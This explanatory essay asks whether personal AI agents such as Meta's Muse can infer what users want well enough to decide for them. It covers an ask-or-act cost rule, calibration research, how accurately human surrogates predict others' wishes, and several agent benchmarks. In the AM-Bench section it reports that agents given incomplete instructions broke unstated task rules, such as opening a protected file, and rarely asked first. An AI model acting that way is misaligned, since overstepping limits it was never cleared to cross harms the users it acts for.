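# Can AI agents infer what people need, and predict what they will do, well enough to decide for them?

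## What is claimed for personal AI agents, and what would have to be true?

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, its user, in that person's own apps and accounts. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model but only replies, and the user decides what to do with the reply. An agent also has tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, so it can send a message or pay for a hotel room itself. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* gives the example of a business trip, for which the agent checks the flight confirmations in the user's email, finds the gaps in the calendar, looks into transport and draws up a schedule, so the user doesn't have to move between apps.

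Technology companies have promised something like personal AI agents for decades. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, Siegler (2026) lists earlier attempts, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video to Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana. He concludes that the technology was never good enough, since it could get through a demo or two but broke nearly everywhere else. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* says Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, turned out "disappointingly moronic". According to Siegler, the new agents differ from the old assistants because they can work proactively, without an explicit request. This is harder than following instructions, because the agent needs some idea of what its user would have asked for, and of whether the user would have wanted anything done at all.

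### What the companies promise

Fidji Simo, who then ran applications at OpenAI, stated the claim plainly in 2025 in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She wrote that most agents still wait for instructions, and that "the real breakthrough" will come when assistants "understand your goals and help you reach them" unprompted. Her model was the human assistant employed by rich people, who can "understand their preferences, anticipate their needs". The average American household, she noted, spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. The product she was announcing, ChatGPT Pulse, did much less than such an assistant. Once a day it used the user's chats, feedback, email and calendar to produce a set of updates.

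Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, described an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals" in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay. It would run on glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he wrote that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on relationships, health, career, finances and the home. His own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients.

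Four weeks later Meta launched Muse, which is designed to be more proactive and run longer than a typical chatbot, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In a launch message quoted by The National, Zuckerberg called it the agent that "understands your goals and works 24/7 to get things done for you". According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can make suggestions unprompted, act on a detail the user mentioned only once, fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and take friends' dietary restrictions into account before sending dinner invitations.

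Meta's rivals make similar claims. At its 2026 developer conference, Google announced its own always-on agent, Gemini Spark, which users can give work by email (The Next Web, *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called "dots". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the audience that they could delegate to a dot as they would to "a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). OpenAI also said that dots present their work "the way you would do it, sometimes before you even think to ask" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI's Dots explained*). *OpenAI's Dots explained* also reports that the dots ran into problems a few times in the live demonstrations.

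These phrases describe different abilities. An agent that "understands your goals" would have to know what the user wants, and one that does something "the way you would do it" would have to predict what the user would do. To "anticipate their needs", an agent would have to know what is good for people, and to "get things done" it would have to act. An agent could do any one of these and fail at the rest.

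### How an agent runs

A personal agent works in a loop. When a user asks, "Book me a hotel for the Lisbon conference," a program around the model assembles one long text containing the request, the agent's standing instructions, a list of available tools and stored notes about the user. The model processes this text and produces a next step, such as a calendar search for "Lisbon". The program runs the search and adds the result to the text, in this case that the conference lasts from Tuesday to Thursday. The model then processes the longer text and produces another step, perhaps a search on a booking site. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, or until the program stops to get the user's consent, as Muse does before a purchase.

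OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described this as a model choosing from "a toolbox of agentic skills" and using its own computer. Muse, Spark and dots all run on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software in a data centre, so the loop can continue while the user's phone is off. The Indian Express reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot has no task, it keeps researching in the background, though in that mode it can read but cannot send or change anything.

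Because of this design, an agent's only information about its user is the text given to the model. Anything else the model contributes is knowledge of people in general. The agent also has to deal with details the user left out of a request. A booking site, for example, won't accept a booking without the dates, the number of guests and the type of room. If the user didn't specify one of these, the agent must find it in its notes, guess, or ask.

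### One hotel, four answers

Suppose the user is Ana, a researcher who speaks at nine on Tuesday morning. When she asked for "a hotel for the conference", she meant three nights within walking distance of the venue, at no more than the €150 a night that her university reimburses. She didn't say this because it was obvious to her. *Intent inference* means working out what she meant from the incomplete request, its context or her history.

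If Ana had looked through the photographs and chosen for herself, she would have picked the hotel in the old town with the roof terrace, half an hour away by tram, as she did on her last two trips. Forecasting that choice is *behaviour prediction*, a term that covers how people answer surveys as well as what they buy or do. Her choice is also evidence of her *preference*, meaning how she ranks the options, but the evidence is imperfect because she may never have scrolled down to the hotel she would have ranked first.

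A *need* here is what would serve a person's interests, whether or not they ask for it or choose it. Ana sleeps badly on noisy streets and the talk matters to her career, so she may need a dull, quiet hotel two streets from the venue.

The room that the agent books is a *delegated decision*, a choice that the agent makes for the user and that takes effect for them. It may match none of the above. For example, the agent might pay for a non-refundable room in whichever hotel came top of the search results.

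An agent can likewise make one of these mistakes without making the others. It could satisfy every condition Ana had in mind and still put her above a nightclub. It could reproduce her habits perfectly, and she would be on a tram at nine. If it booked the quiet hotel at €190 a night, she would sleep well but be €120 out of pocket, because the agent had missed what she took for granted about the price. It might also choose the ideal hotel by luck, so one good booking is little evidence that an agent understands anybody.

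For many travellers, the nearest decent hotel within the budget is the right answer on all four counts. That may be partly why "understanding" sounds like one ability, and why a demonstration with an ordinary request can look convincing. The differences appear when the user or the circumstances are slightly unusual, which will happen often for an agent that handles someone's health, career and finances.

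### From better models to decisions

No company spells out its reasoning as an argument, but the pieces are there in their texts. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Language models are improving fast.
2. Agents have access to more and more personal data.
3. Therefore agents will understand the people they work for.
4. Therefore agents can decide for them.

Within one paragraph, Simo moves from the abilities of AI models to their use in a person's life. She writes that OpenAI's reasoning models handle science, coding and mathematics at close to PhD level, and that Pulse "takes that intelligence and applies it proactively to your everyday life". Zuckerberg opens his 2025 essay by saying that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and soon describes one that knows us deeply.

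The least controversial part is that models are improving. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the company's newest model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was talking about his own product, but such claims can be checked against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. However, the usual benchmarks test tasks such as mathematics problems, which have the same answer whoever sets them and include everything needed to solve them. The right hotel for Ana depends on facts about her, most of which her request left out. Evidence that general progress carries over to such choices would have to come from tests in which the correct answer changes with the person. The inference holds up if newer models improve on those tests by a similar margin, and fails if their scores there stay flat while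 their mathematics improves.

It is reasonable to expect some carry-over, because a stronger model is more likely to connect the nine o'clock slot in the conference programme with a tram timetable and an old note about bad sleep. It can also draw on what most people want from a hotel, which covers a lot of what any one person wants. But some of the evidence it needs may not exist. Ana may not have decided whether she would rather save money or sleep well, in which case even a very capable model can only detect the gap and prompt her for an answer.

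More data might close part of the gap, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise. SiliconANGLE points out that Muse needs to connect to the user's email, calendar, finances, health and fitness apps and smart home, which is far more than Facebook or Instagram can access. Hindustan Times remarks that without a calendar or a credit card, a personal agent is little more than "a glorified chatbot". It is uncertain whether people will grant that access, especially to Meta, given its history. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, calls the agent a hard sell for a company that depends on advertising, and recalls the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users.

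Even with full access to a person's data, an agent may be able to do more for them without knowing much more about what they want. Simo is right that every new data stream "will create even more actions that your AI assistant can take", but a payment card lets an agent pay for a hotel room and doesn't help it choose one. Ana's past statements are more useful, though they show what she did and seldom why. Her bill for two nights in the old town looks the same whether she loved the terrace or a colleague chose the hotel. Running the same agent for the same people with and without their records would show how much more it gets right with them.

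"Understand" in the third step needs a separate test for each of its meanings. To test intent inference, researchers can have people write down in full what they want, give the agent a version with pieces missing, and see whether it recovers the missing pieces or asks about them. To test behaviour prediction, they can hold back some of a person's real answers or choices and have the model forecast them. The model's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess. If 70 of every 100 people at the conference take the nearest hotel, guessing "the nearest" every time is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. Needs are harder to test because a person's choice can't be treated as the correct answer. Researchers would have to look at how things turned out, or at what people say on reflection, and both are open to dispute.

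In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg offers an alternative to all this testing. He argues that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so once billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and values rather than the company's. The argument seems weak to the extent that users cannot see what they are trusting. Mass adoption would show that people are content with their agents, but Ana never saw the hotels that her agent passed over, so she has little to scrutinize. The essay also does not distinguish people's goals from their interests, although what Ana asked for differed from what would have served her.

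Even if all the earlier steps held, the last one, from understanding people to deciding for them, would not follow. Zuckerberg holds that there is no single objective answer to what makes the best life, and that people should decide what matters in their own. That suggests the user should set the goals and the agent should work out how to meet them. This works for "the cheapest flight before noon", but less well when the agent has to weigh Ana's sleep against her money, because that is a choice between goals, even if a small one. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, raised a different objection, telling Osmonbekov that Zuckerberg would "delegate things that other people savor". If someone enjoys choosing the weekend's recipe with a child, they lose that pleasure when an agent chooses for them, even if it chooses perfectly.

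A test of delegated decisions would therefore compare the agent's choices with those users would have made unaided, or with those of a good human assistant, and judge both by their results. It should include sellers who try to steer the agent, and it should ask users which decisions they wanted to make themselves. An average score would not be enough, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. If the agent books Ana the wrong room, she loses a few minutes on a refundable rate but three nights' money on a non-refundable one. The agent may therefore be accurate enough to book refundable rooms without asking her, but not non-refundable ones.

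## How accurate must an agent be before it decides without asking?

As with Ana's hotel room, the answer depends on what a mistake costs, and some simple arithmetic turns that cost into a threshold.

### A rule for acting or asking

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's choice is one the user would approve, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *c* the cost of asking, which covers the user's time and the annoyance of an interruption. An agent that acts at once causes a loss of *L* in a fraction 1 − *p* of cases, so its average loss per decision is (1 − *p*)*L*. An agent that asks first and gets the right answer costs the user *c* every time and nothing more. Acting without asking is therefore better when

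(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question costs the user $0.50, or one minute of their time at $30 an hour. If a wrong grocery item costs $5 to fix, the agent should choose the item itself if its accuracy is above 1 − 0.50/5 = 90%. For a non-refundable $400 flight, the threshold is 1 − 0.50/400 = 99.875%, or one mistake in 800 bookings. An agent that is right 95% of the time should therefore choose the groceries itself, where guessing costs 25 cents on average, but ask about the flight, where guessing costs $20 on average.

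Any fixed confidence threshold therefore rests on an assumption about how bad a mistake is compared with a question. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) describes an assistant for a mixed-reality headset, which overlays virtual objects on the real room. When its confidence is above 80%, the assistant rearranges the display at once and lets the user undo the change; otherwise it asks. By the rule, 80% is the right threshold if a mistake is five times as bad as a question. That ratio seems plausible for a virtual window that the user can put back with one command, but a mistake about the flight is 800 times as bad.

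The rule is a special case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and apply it to agents built on language models. Their agent gives a probability to each thing the user might want and works out how good its best action would be without asking. It then finds the best action after each possible answer to a question and averages how good those actions would be. The value of the question is the second figure minus the first, and the agent asks only if this exceeds *c*. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases a test on this point, in which a program computes how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact known only to the user stayed hidden.

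Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Fixed thresholds could do nearly as well, but only if they were retuned. In one set of games, the best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty for asking a question was low and 0.5 when it was ten times higher. At the highest penalty in those games, an agent that never asked anything would have done better than the method.

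The same reasoning applies to looking things up. According to *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), an agent should search before it answers whenever its expected accuracy after the search, discounted for the delay, is at least as high as its accuracy now. A personal agent should normally check the calendar before asking the user, because checking is usually less disruptive.

### Twenty decisions in a row

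A personal agent makes many decisions, so even a small error rate can make at least one mistake likely. If each of twenty independent decisions has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, each decision would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

How much this matters depends on how the losses combine. In a basket of twenty groceries, they add up. The agent will get one item wrong on average, at a cost of $5, whereas asking about every item would cost $10. The agent should therefore still choose by itself, although nearly two in three baskets will contain a mistake. A single *approval step*, where the agent must stop until the user confirms, might work better. If the user would catch every mistake by looking through the basket before payment, the check is worth up to $5, or ten minutes of their time.

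If Ana's agent gets the date of her talk wrong, it will also get the flight, the hotel and the airport transfer wrong. That would waste the cost of the whole trip, so the agent should ask about the date even when it is fairly sure of it. The 36% figure is correct only if errors are independent. When errors share a cause, the chance of a flawless run is higher than 36%, but a run with one error is more likely to have several.

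### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the user always answers correctly. If the user is right only with probability *q*, asking costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and acting is better when (*q* − *p*)*L* < *c*. For the $400 flight, if the user is right 99% of the time, the agent's threshold falls from 99.875% to 98.875%. If the agent is at least as reliable as the user's answer, there is no point in asking.

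Users may be particularly unreliable when checking finished work. In a user study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work saved people time but barely helped them tell correct results from incorrect ones. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong result. A user's click on "approve" is therefore weaker evidence than an answer to a specific question such as "Which day do you fly?"

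The agent must also know how much its mistakes could cost, including rare, serious ones that are easy to leave out. Suppose that 99 in 100 grocery mistakes cost $5 and the other one costs $1,000, because someone in the household has an allergy. The average loss per mistake is then almost $15, which raises the threshold from 90% to nearly 97%. The burden of answering questions varies too. A question is more disruptive during a meeting than on the sofa, and the tenth question of the day is probably more of a burden than the first. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

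Finally, the agent needs an accurate *p*, so it must be *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated agent is 90% confident about each of a hundred bookings, about ninety of them will suit the user. An agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time will buy groceries without asking, and its mistakes will cost an average of $1.50 an item, three times the cost of a question.

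To know when to ask, an agent must be well calibrated and also less confident in the cases where it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but no one can tell from its reports which predictions are likely to be wrong.

### Do language models know when they are unsure what a user wants?

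The most direct evidence comes from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026). Matsnev took two existing collections of agent tasks, online shopping and simulated household chores, and removed something the agent needed to know from half of the requests. A shopping request might lose its colour or material, and a chore might become "put a mug somewhere". Five language models worked through the tasks. At each step, the model rated how incomplete the request was from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification if its rating was 0.5 or higher. If it asked about a request that was in fact incomplete, it received the full version.

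The results varied widely by model and type of request. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete chores but only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of its shopping questions concerned requests that were already complete. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, and roughly seven in ten of its shopping questions were justified. A DeepSeek model caught 93% of the incomplete chores, but about four in ten of its questions were unnecessary. The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because each rests on about a hundred tasks and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The test is also somewhat unfair to a model that guesses, because a missing colour matters only to a user who cares about colour. Still, the results show that an agent that notices missing details in one kind of request may overlook them in another.

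Matsnev also compared GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions with its success at the tasks. Its confidence was too high in every collection of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the collection. Confidence scores could still help identify failures if they were lower for failed attempts. In the shopping tasks, they were somewhat lower for failed attempts when he combined them over all the steps of an attempt. However, random numbers combined over the same steps identified failures nearly as well, largely because longer attempts fail more often.

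Research on factual and reasoning questions, which is more plentiful, also finds overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were too confident on average, especially on hard tasks, but not confident enough on the easiest ones. An agent with the same pattern would guess at difficult requests and ask its user needlessly about simple ones. This may be because a model's stated confidence measures something other than accuracy. In an experiment for *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the stated confidence of Gemma 4 31B predicted very well whether the model would stand by its answer or decline to give one, but was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

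*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that large models can be roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although tuning them on human feedback can make their reported confidence less reliable. Dong and colleagues found that models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases. The better results probably won't carry over to Ana's hotel, because a model can learn about animals from its training text, but that text may not include her wishes.

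For now, designers should probably not use a model's stated confidence as *p*, but they could count how often users return or change the agent's choices of a given kind. This works for groceries, where mistakes are cheap and happen often enough to count. It hardly works for the flight, because a tester would need to see about 2,400 bookings in a row without a mistake to be 95% sure that the agent makes fewer than one in 800. No traveller books that many flights, and a tester can learn little about a traveller with unusual wishes from other travellers' records. Reducing the loss from a mistake is much easier. If the airline lets the user cancel for $5, the agent needs to be right about the flight only 90% of the time, the same as for the groceries.

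### How well people decide for one another

People also decide for others, and researchers have studied this most closely in medicine. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient named in advance, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Since nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want, the studies used hypothetical scenarios. Patients said which treatments they would want if, for example, a stroke had left them in a coma, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed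 their wishes with them.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a similar overall figure, with agreement ranging from 33% to 100% and a median of 71%. The evidence on whether discussion helps is more mixed. One study in that review linked earlier conversations to considerably better predictions, but *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, talking may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

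A high rate of agreement can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but this was at best slightly better than chance. In one scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted a drug that dissolves blood clots. The surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly, while guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 195 times.

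Some of the errors may come from the surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that they cannot entirely put their own wishes aside, and that they may accept different risks than the patient would. Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's wishes at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Researchers have proposed using algorithms to predict patients' wishes instead, and most of the surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea.

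Couples find everyday tastes hard to predict too. In *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010), 58 couples rated 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and predicted each other's ratings. They predicted the exact rating 40.2% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, but believed they were right 61.7% of the time. Predicting the most popular rating for each item would have been right 39.9% of the time. The test was strict, because only exact matches counted and the researchers chose uncommon items so that partners couldn't rely on remembered opinions. The participants' own ratings also changed. Six to eight weeks later, they repeated only 53.1% of them.

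With familiar foods, couples do somewhat better. *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018) found that 2,854 people in a representative German panel misjudged their partners' preferences by about one point on a seven-point scale. Older couples did worse than younger ones in the earlier study, but in this panel accuracy rose slightly with the length of the relationship, by 0.15 points for thirty more years together. If the same holds for agents, a long history with a user may improve their predictions less than companies expect.

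### The right standard of comparison

None of these percentages is directly a value for *p*, because people will often approve of a choice they wouldn't have made themselves. Ana might be happy with a dish that her partner wrongly thought was her favourite. The figures do show that perfection is an unreasonable standard. The rule doesn't require it, and for the groceries the threshold is a little over 90%.

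It is fair to compare an agent with another person when the user can't be reached, or would otherwise have left the job to an assistant or a spouse. But the surrogates' 68% accuracy shouldn't be the standard for agents. Doctors rely on surrogates because they can't ask the patient, whereas an agent can ask Ana on her phone. If each question costs $0.50, an agent that is right 68% of the time should act without asking only when a mistake would cost less than about $1.56.

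When the user is available, the agent should compare its own accuracy with the user's, which depends on when it asks. Suppose the agent is right about the $400 flight 98.5% of the time, and Ana, tired and hurried at midnight, would be right 98% of the time. Asking her then would make a mistake more likely. At breakfast she might be right 99.9% of the time, which would make her answer worth $5.60 to her, or $5.10 after subtracting the 50-cent cost of the question. The agent should therefore wait until morning, unless it expects the fare to rise by more than $5.10 overnight.

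## Can agents work out what an incomplete request leaves unsaid?

Requests often leave out details that turn out to matter. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rewrote a question after reading the agent's answer, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope of the question, such as the period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format.

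These figures don't show how common incomplete requests are, because they leave out everyone who was happy with the first answer. They do suggest that people may not know what to specify until they see an answer without it. An agent therefore has to notice the gap itself before the rule for whether to act or ask can help.

### Building a test out of missing information

To test this, researchers delete part of a complete request, as Matsnev did with requests about shopping and household chores. The agent receives only Ana's "a hotel for the conference", while a second language model plays Ana and reveals the deleted details if the agent asks for them. A grader then compares the agent's work with the complete request. An ordinary program can grade exact details, such as the number of nights, and another language model can grade matters of judgement.

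The simulated user can spoil the test by giving away too much. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by using separate models to grade the agent and to play the user. A hidden supervisor marks the agent's work against private criteria and passes on only a rough indication of progress. The simulated user sees only that indication and the agent's visible output, so it can complain as a customer would without leaking the criteria.

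An agent can supply a missing detail correctly without being told, ask about it, or carry on without it. Many tests record only whether the finished work was correct, so an agent that waits for the user's corrections can get the same result as one that needed none, even though its user had to do more.

### π-Bench

*π-Bench* (2026), published in May by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and nine other institutions, scores the two things separately. It has five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each works with the agent for 20 sessions, with one task per session, for a total of 100 tasks. Files and conversations carry over between sessions, so the agent can use what it learned in session 3 when it reaches session 15. The tasks, which human experts based on real working routines, contain 524 "hidden intents", requirements that the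 opening request leaves out but that the agent could find in earlier sessions or files, or by asking.

In one session, the researcher asks for a week's meal plan and gives a price range. He doesn't say that he also wants a table, the protein, fat and carbohydrate in each meal, and a fallback plan, but the agent could have worked out all of this from earlier sessions. In its first reply, DeepSeek V3.2 addressed little beyond the price. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a readable table of specific meals available on or near the campus, but the researcher still had to ask for the nutritional values and the fallback plan.

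OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plays all five users. After each reply from the agent, it checks every intent that is still open and gives it one of three labels where one applies:

- *Completed*: the agent satisfied the requirement before the user stated it.
- *Inferred*: the agent asked a specific question about it. The label is misleading, because in ordinary English someone who infers a thing works it out without asking. A general question such as "Anything else?" doesn't count.
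- *Provided*: the agent did neither, so the user stated the requirement. If the agent has asked no specific question, the simulated user states one open requirement per turn.

The session ends once every intent has a label and the agent has given its final reply. If a task has *n* hidden intents, of which the agent completes *a* and asks about *b*, then

proactivity = (*a* + *b*)/*n*.

Each task also has a checklist for the finished work, with items such as a file in the right format or an order for the right quantity. If the agent satisfies *k* of *m* items,

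completeness = *k*/*m*.

An agent that satisfies two of five hidden intents unprompted and asks about a third scores 60% on proactivity, regardless of the quality of its final work.

Averaged over all tasks and three runs, the nine models' proactivity scores ranged from 43.1% (Kimi K2.5) to 67.0% (GPT-5.4), and their completeness scores ranged from 52.1% (Seed2.0 Pro) to 67.6% (Claude Opus 4.6). Even the best model missed about a third of the checklist. By the end of a session, the agent has either dealt with each hidden intent or heard the answer from the user, so the low completeness scores mostly reflect poor execution.

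The gap between the scores was especially wide in five tasks that involved handing over legal matters, where the models averaged 84.1% on completeness but only 38.1% on proactivity. They could usually draft the document, but the user had to raise the missing papers, the obstacles and the follow-up work. In drug design, the models scored higher on proactivity (84.9%) than on completeness (68.0%). The hidden requirements there, such as separating known facts from assumptions, often followed from the science, so a model could meet them without knowing anything about the user.

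### Right guesses count the same as questions

The proactivity formula gives equal credit for a requirement that the agent satisfied unprompted and one that it asked about. An agent that asked a precise question about every hidden intent would score 100%, and so would one that guessed them all correctly. The first would be much more tiresome to use. An appendix to *π-Bench* gives the two separately, as shares of all the hidden intents:

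| Model | Satisfied unprompted | Asked about | Left to the user | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.5% | 8.9% | 34.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.6% | 9.4% | 36.1% | 57.8% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 50.2% | 11.3% | 38.5% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.4% | 10.8% | 43.8% | 60.0% |
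| Kimi K2.5 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 45.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 8.4% | 47.4% | 60.0% |

The models differed mainly in how many intents they satisfied unprompted. None asked about more than 12.3% of all the intents. They asked about only 15% to 28% of the intents they didn't satisfy unprompted, depending on the model, and left the user to bring up the rest.

An agent that meets an unstated requirement may also not have understood the particular user. One hidden intent in a literature task is that the agent should include a link to each paper, which a careful assistant would do for anyone. To measure how much knowledge of the user contributed, the team reran 30 tasks that depended heavily on earlier sessions, this time without those sessions. Across three models, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average and completeness by 2.5. Although the users were simulated, this is close to the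 comparison with and without a person's records that would test the companies' claims about personal data.

History clearly helps, but GPT-5.4 kept most of its score without it, falling from 78.5% to 64.9%. It still dealt with nearly two thirds of the hidden intents in tasks chosen for their dependence on the past, presumably by using general knowledge, the task materials and questions. Much of what π-Bench measures as proactivity is therefore probably competence at a type of work rather than knowledge of Ana, though that competence is still useful to her.

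GPT-5.4 came top on proactivity in this test, and it also played the users and graded the open-ended checklist items. Marking biased towards replies like its own is unlikely to explain much of the scores. Three human experts re-marked 120 sessions and disagreed with 1.5% of the labels for hidden intents and 2.7% of the checklist marks, and audits by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also found little disagreement. GPT-5.4's first place doesn't mean much, because it led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of its own score across runs. If every hidden intent counts equally, instead of every task, Qwen3.6 Plus comes first with 73.6% and GPT-5.4 third with 69.1%.

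### Gaps that don't stop the work

Some gaps, such as missing dates on a booking form, stop the agent until it fills them. But the same form will accept a room that costs more than Ana's limit. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) studies unstated limits like hers. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at Labelbox, a company that sells training data for AI, wrote 205 scenarios around the actions available on an iPhone. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone by following a written specification. The agent couldn't ask questions, but it could discover the unstated requirement by exploring the simulated phone.

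In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can both listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the earbuds is easy, but each listener would then hear only one stereo channel, so the agent also has to switch the phone to mono. It must then centre the sound balance, which is set far to the right, and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. Other scenarios involve deleting old files without destroying the only copy, or forwarding an email thread without the internal remarks about prices.

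The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements, so many failures were near misses. In the 156 partial failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, agents often acted on what they first saw, without checking the calendar or the current settings. Some switched on the main feature but left out the settings it depended on.

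The authors revised scenarios during drafting to make them harder, then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The score is therefore best read as a comparison between models on difficult cases, and a personal agent wouldn't necessarily fail half of its ordinary requests. The score also depends on the authors' view of what users expect. Someone who hears badly in one ear, for example, might have moved the sound balance on purpose, so centring it could be a mistake. Two independent experts reviewed every scenario to remove idiosyncrasies, but a single correct answer can't suit every user.

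Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. This is evidence that models don't automatically get better at inferring intent as they improve in general, though the selection of scenarios may have affected some models more than others.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison and uses more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as producing a report from access logs. One version is complete, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, which are the programs that run an agent's loop and give the model its tools.

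With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and succeeded at 76.5%, where success means finishing without breaking any of the task's rules. When the goal was missing, they finished only 13.8%. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% but succeeded at none, because they broke a rule omitted from the instructions in every task they finished. A score of zero is harsh, since nobody can be expected to obey an unknown rule, but an agent could have asked before it opened a protected file. The agents rarely asked anything when constraints were unclear.

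The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the request. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would recover everything the request left out. It still suggests that agents ask about gaps that stop them from proceeding but not about other gaps.

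The two GPT-5.6 models also went from the highest success rates with complete instructions to the lowest, on average, with incomplete ones. This doesn't seem to be because they paused to ask questions, since the models stayed in the same order in the estimates that gave credit for asking. A company that chose a model for its scores on fully specified tasks could therefore pick one that does worse on the requests people actually make.

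Users may not notice the gap in their request afterwards either. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave both versions to three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. Without the details, the reports covered significantly less of what the full question called for. Yet for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. The agents had often filled the gap with an assumption and written a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question.

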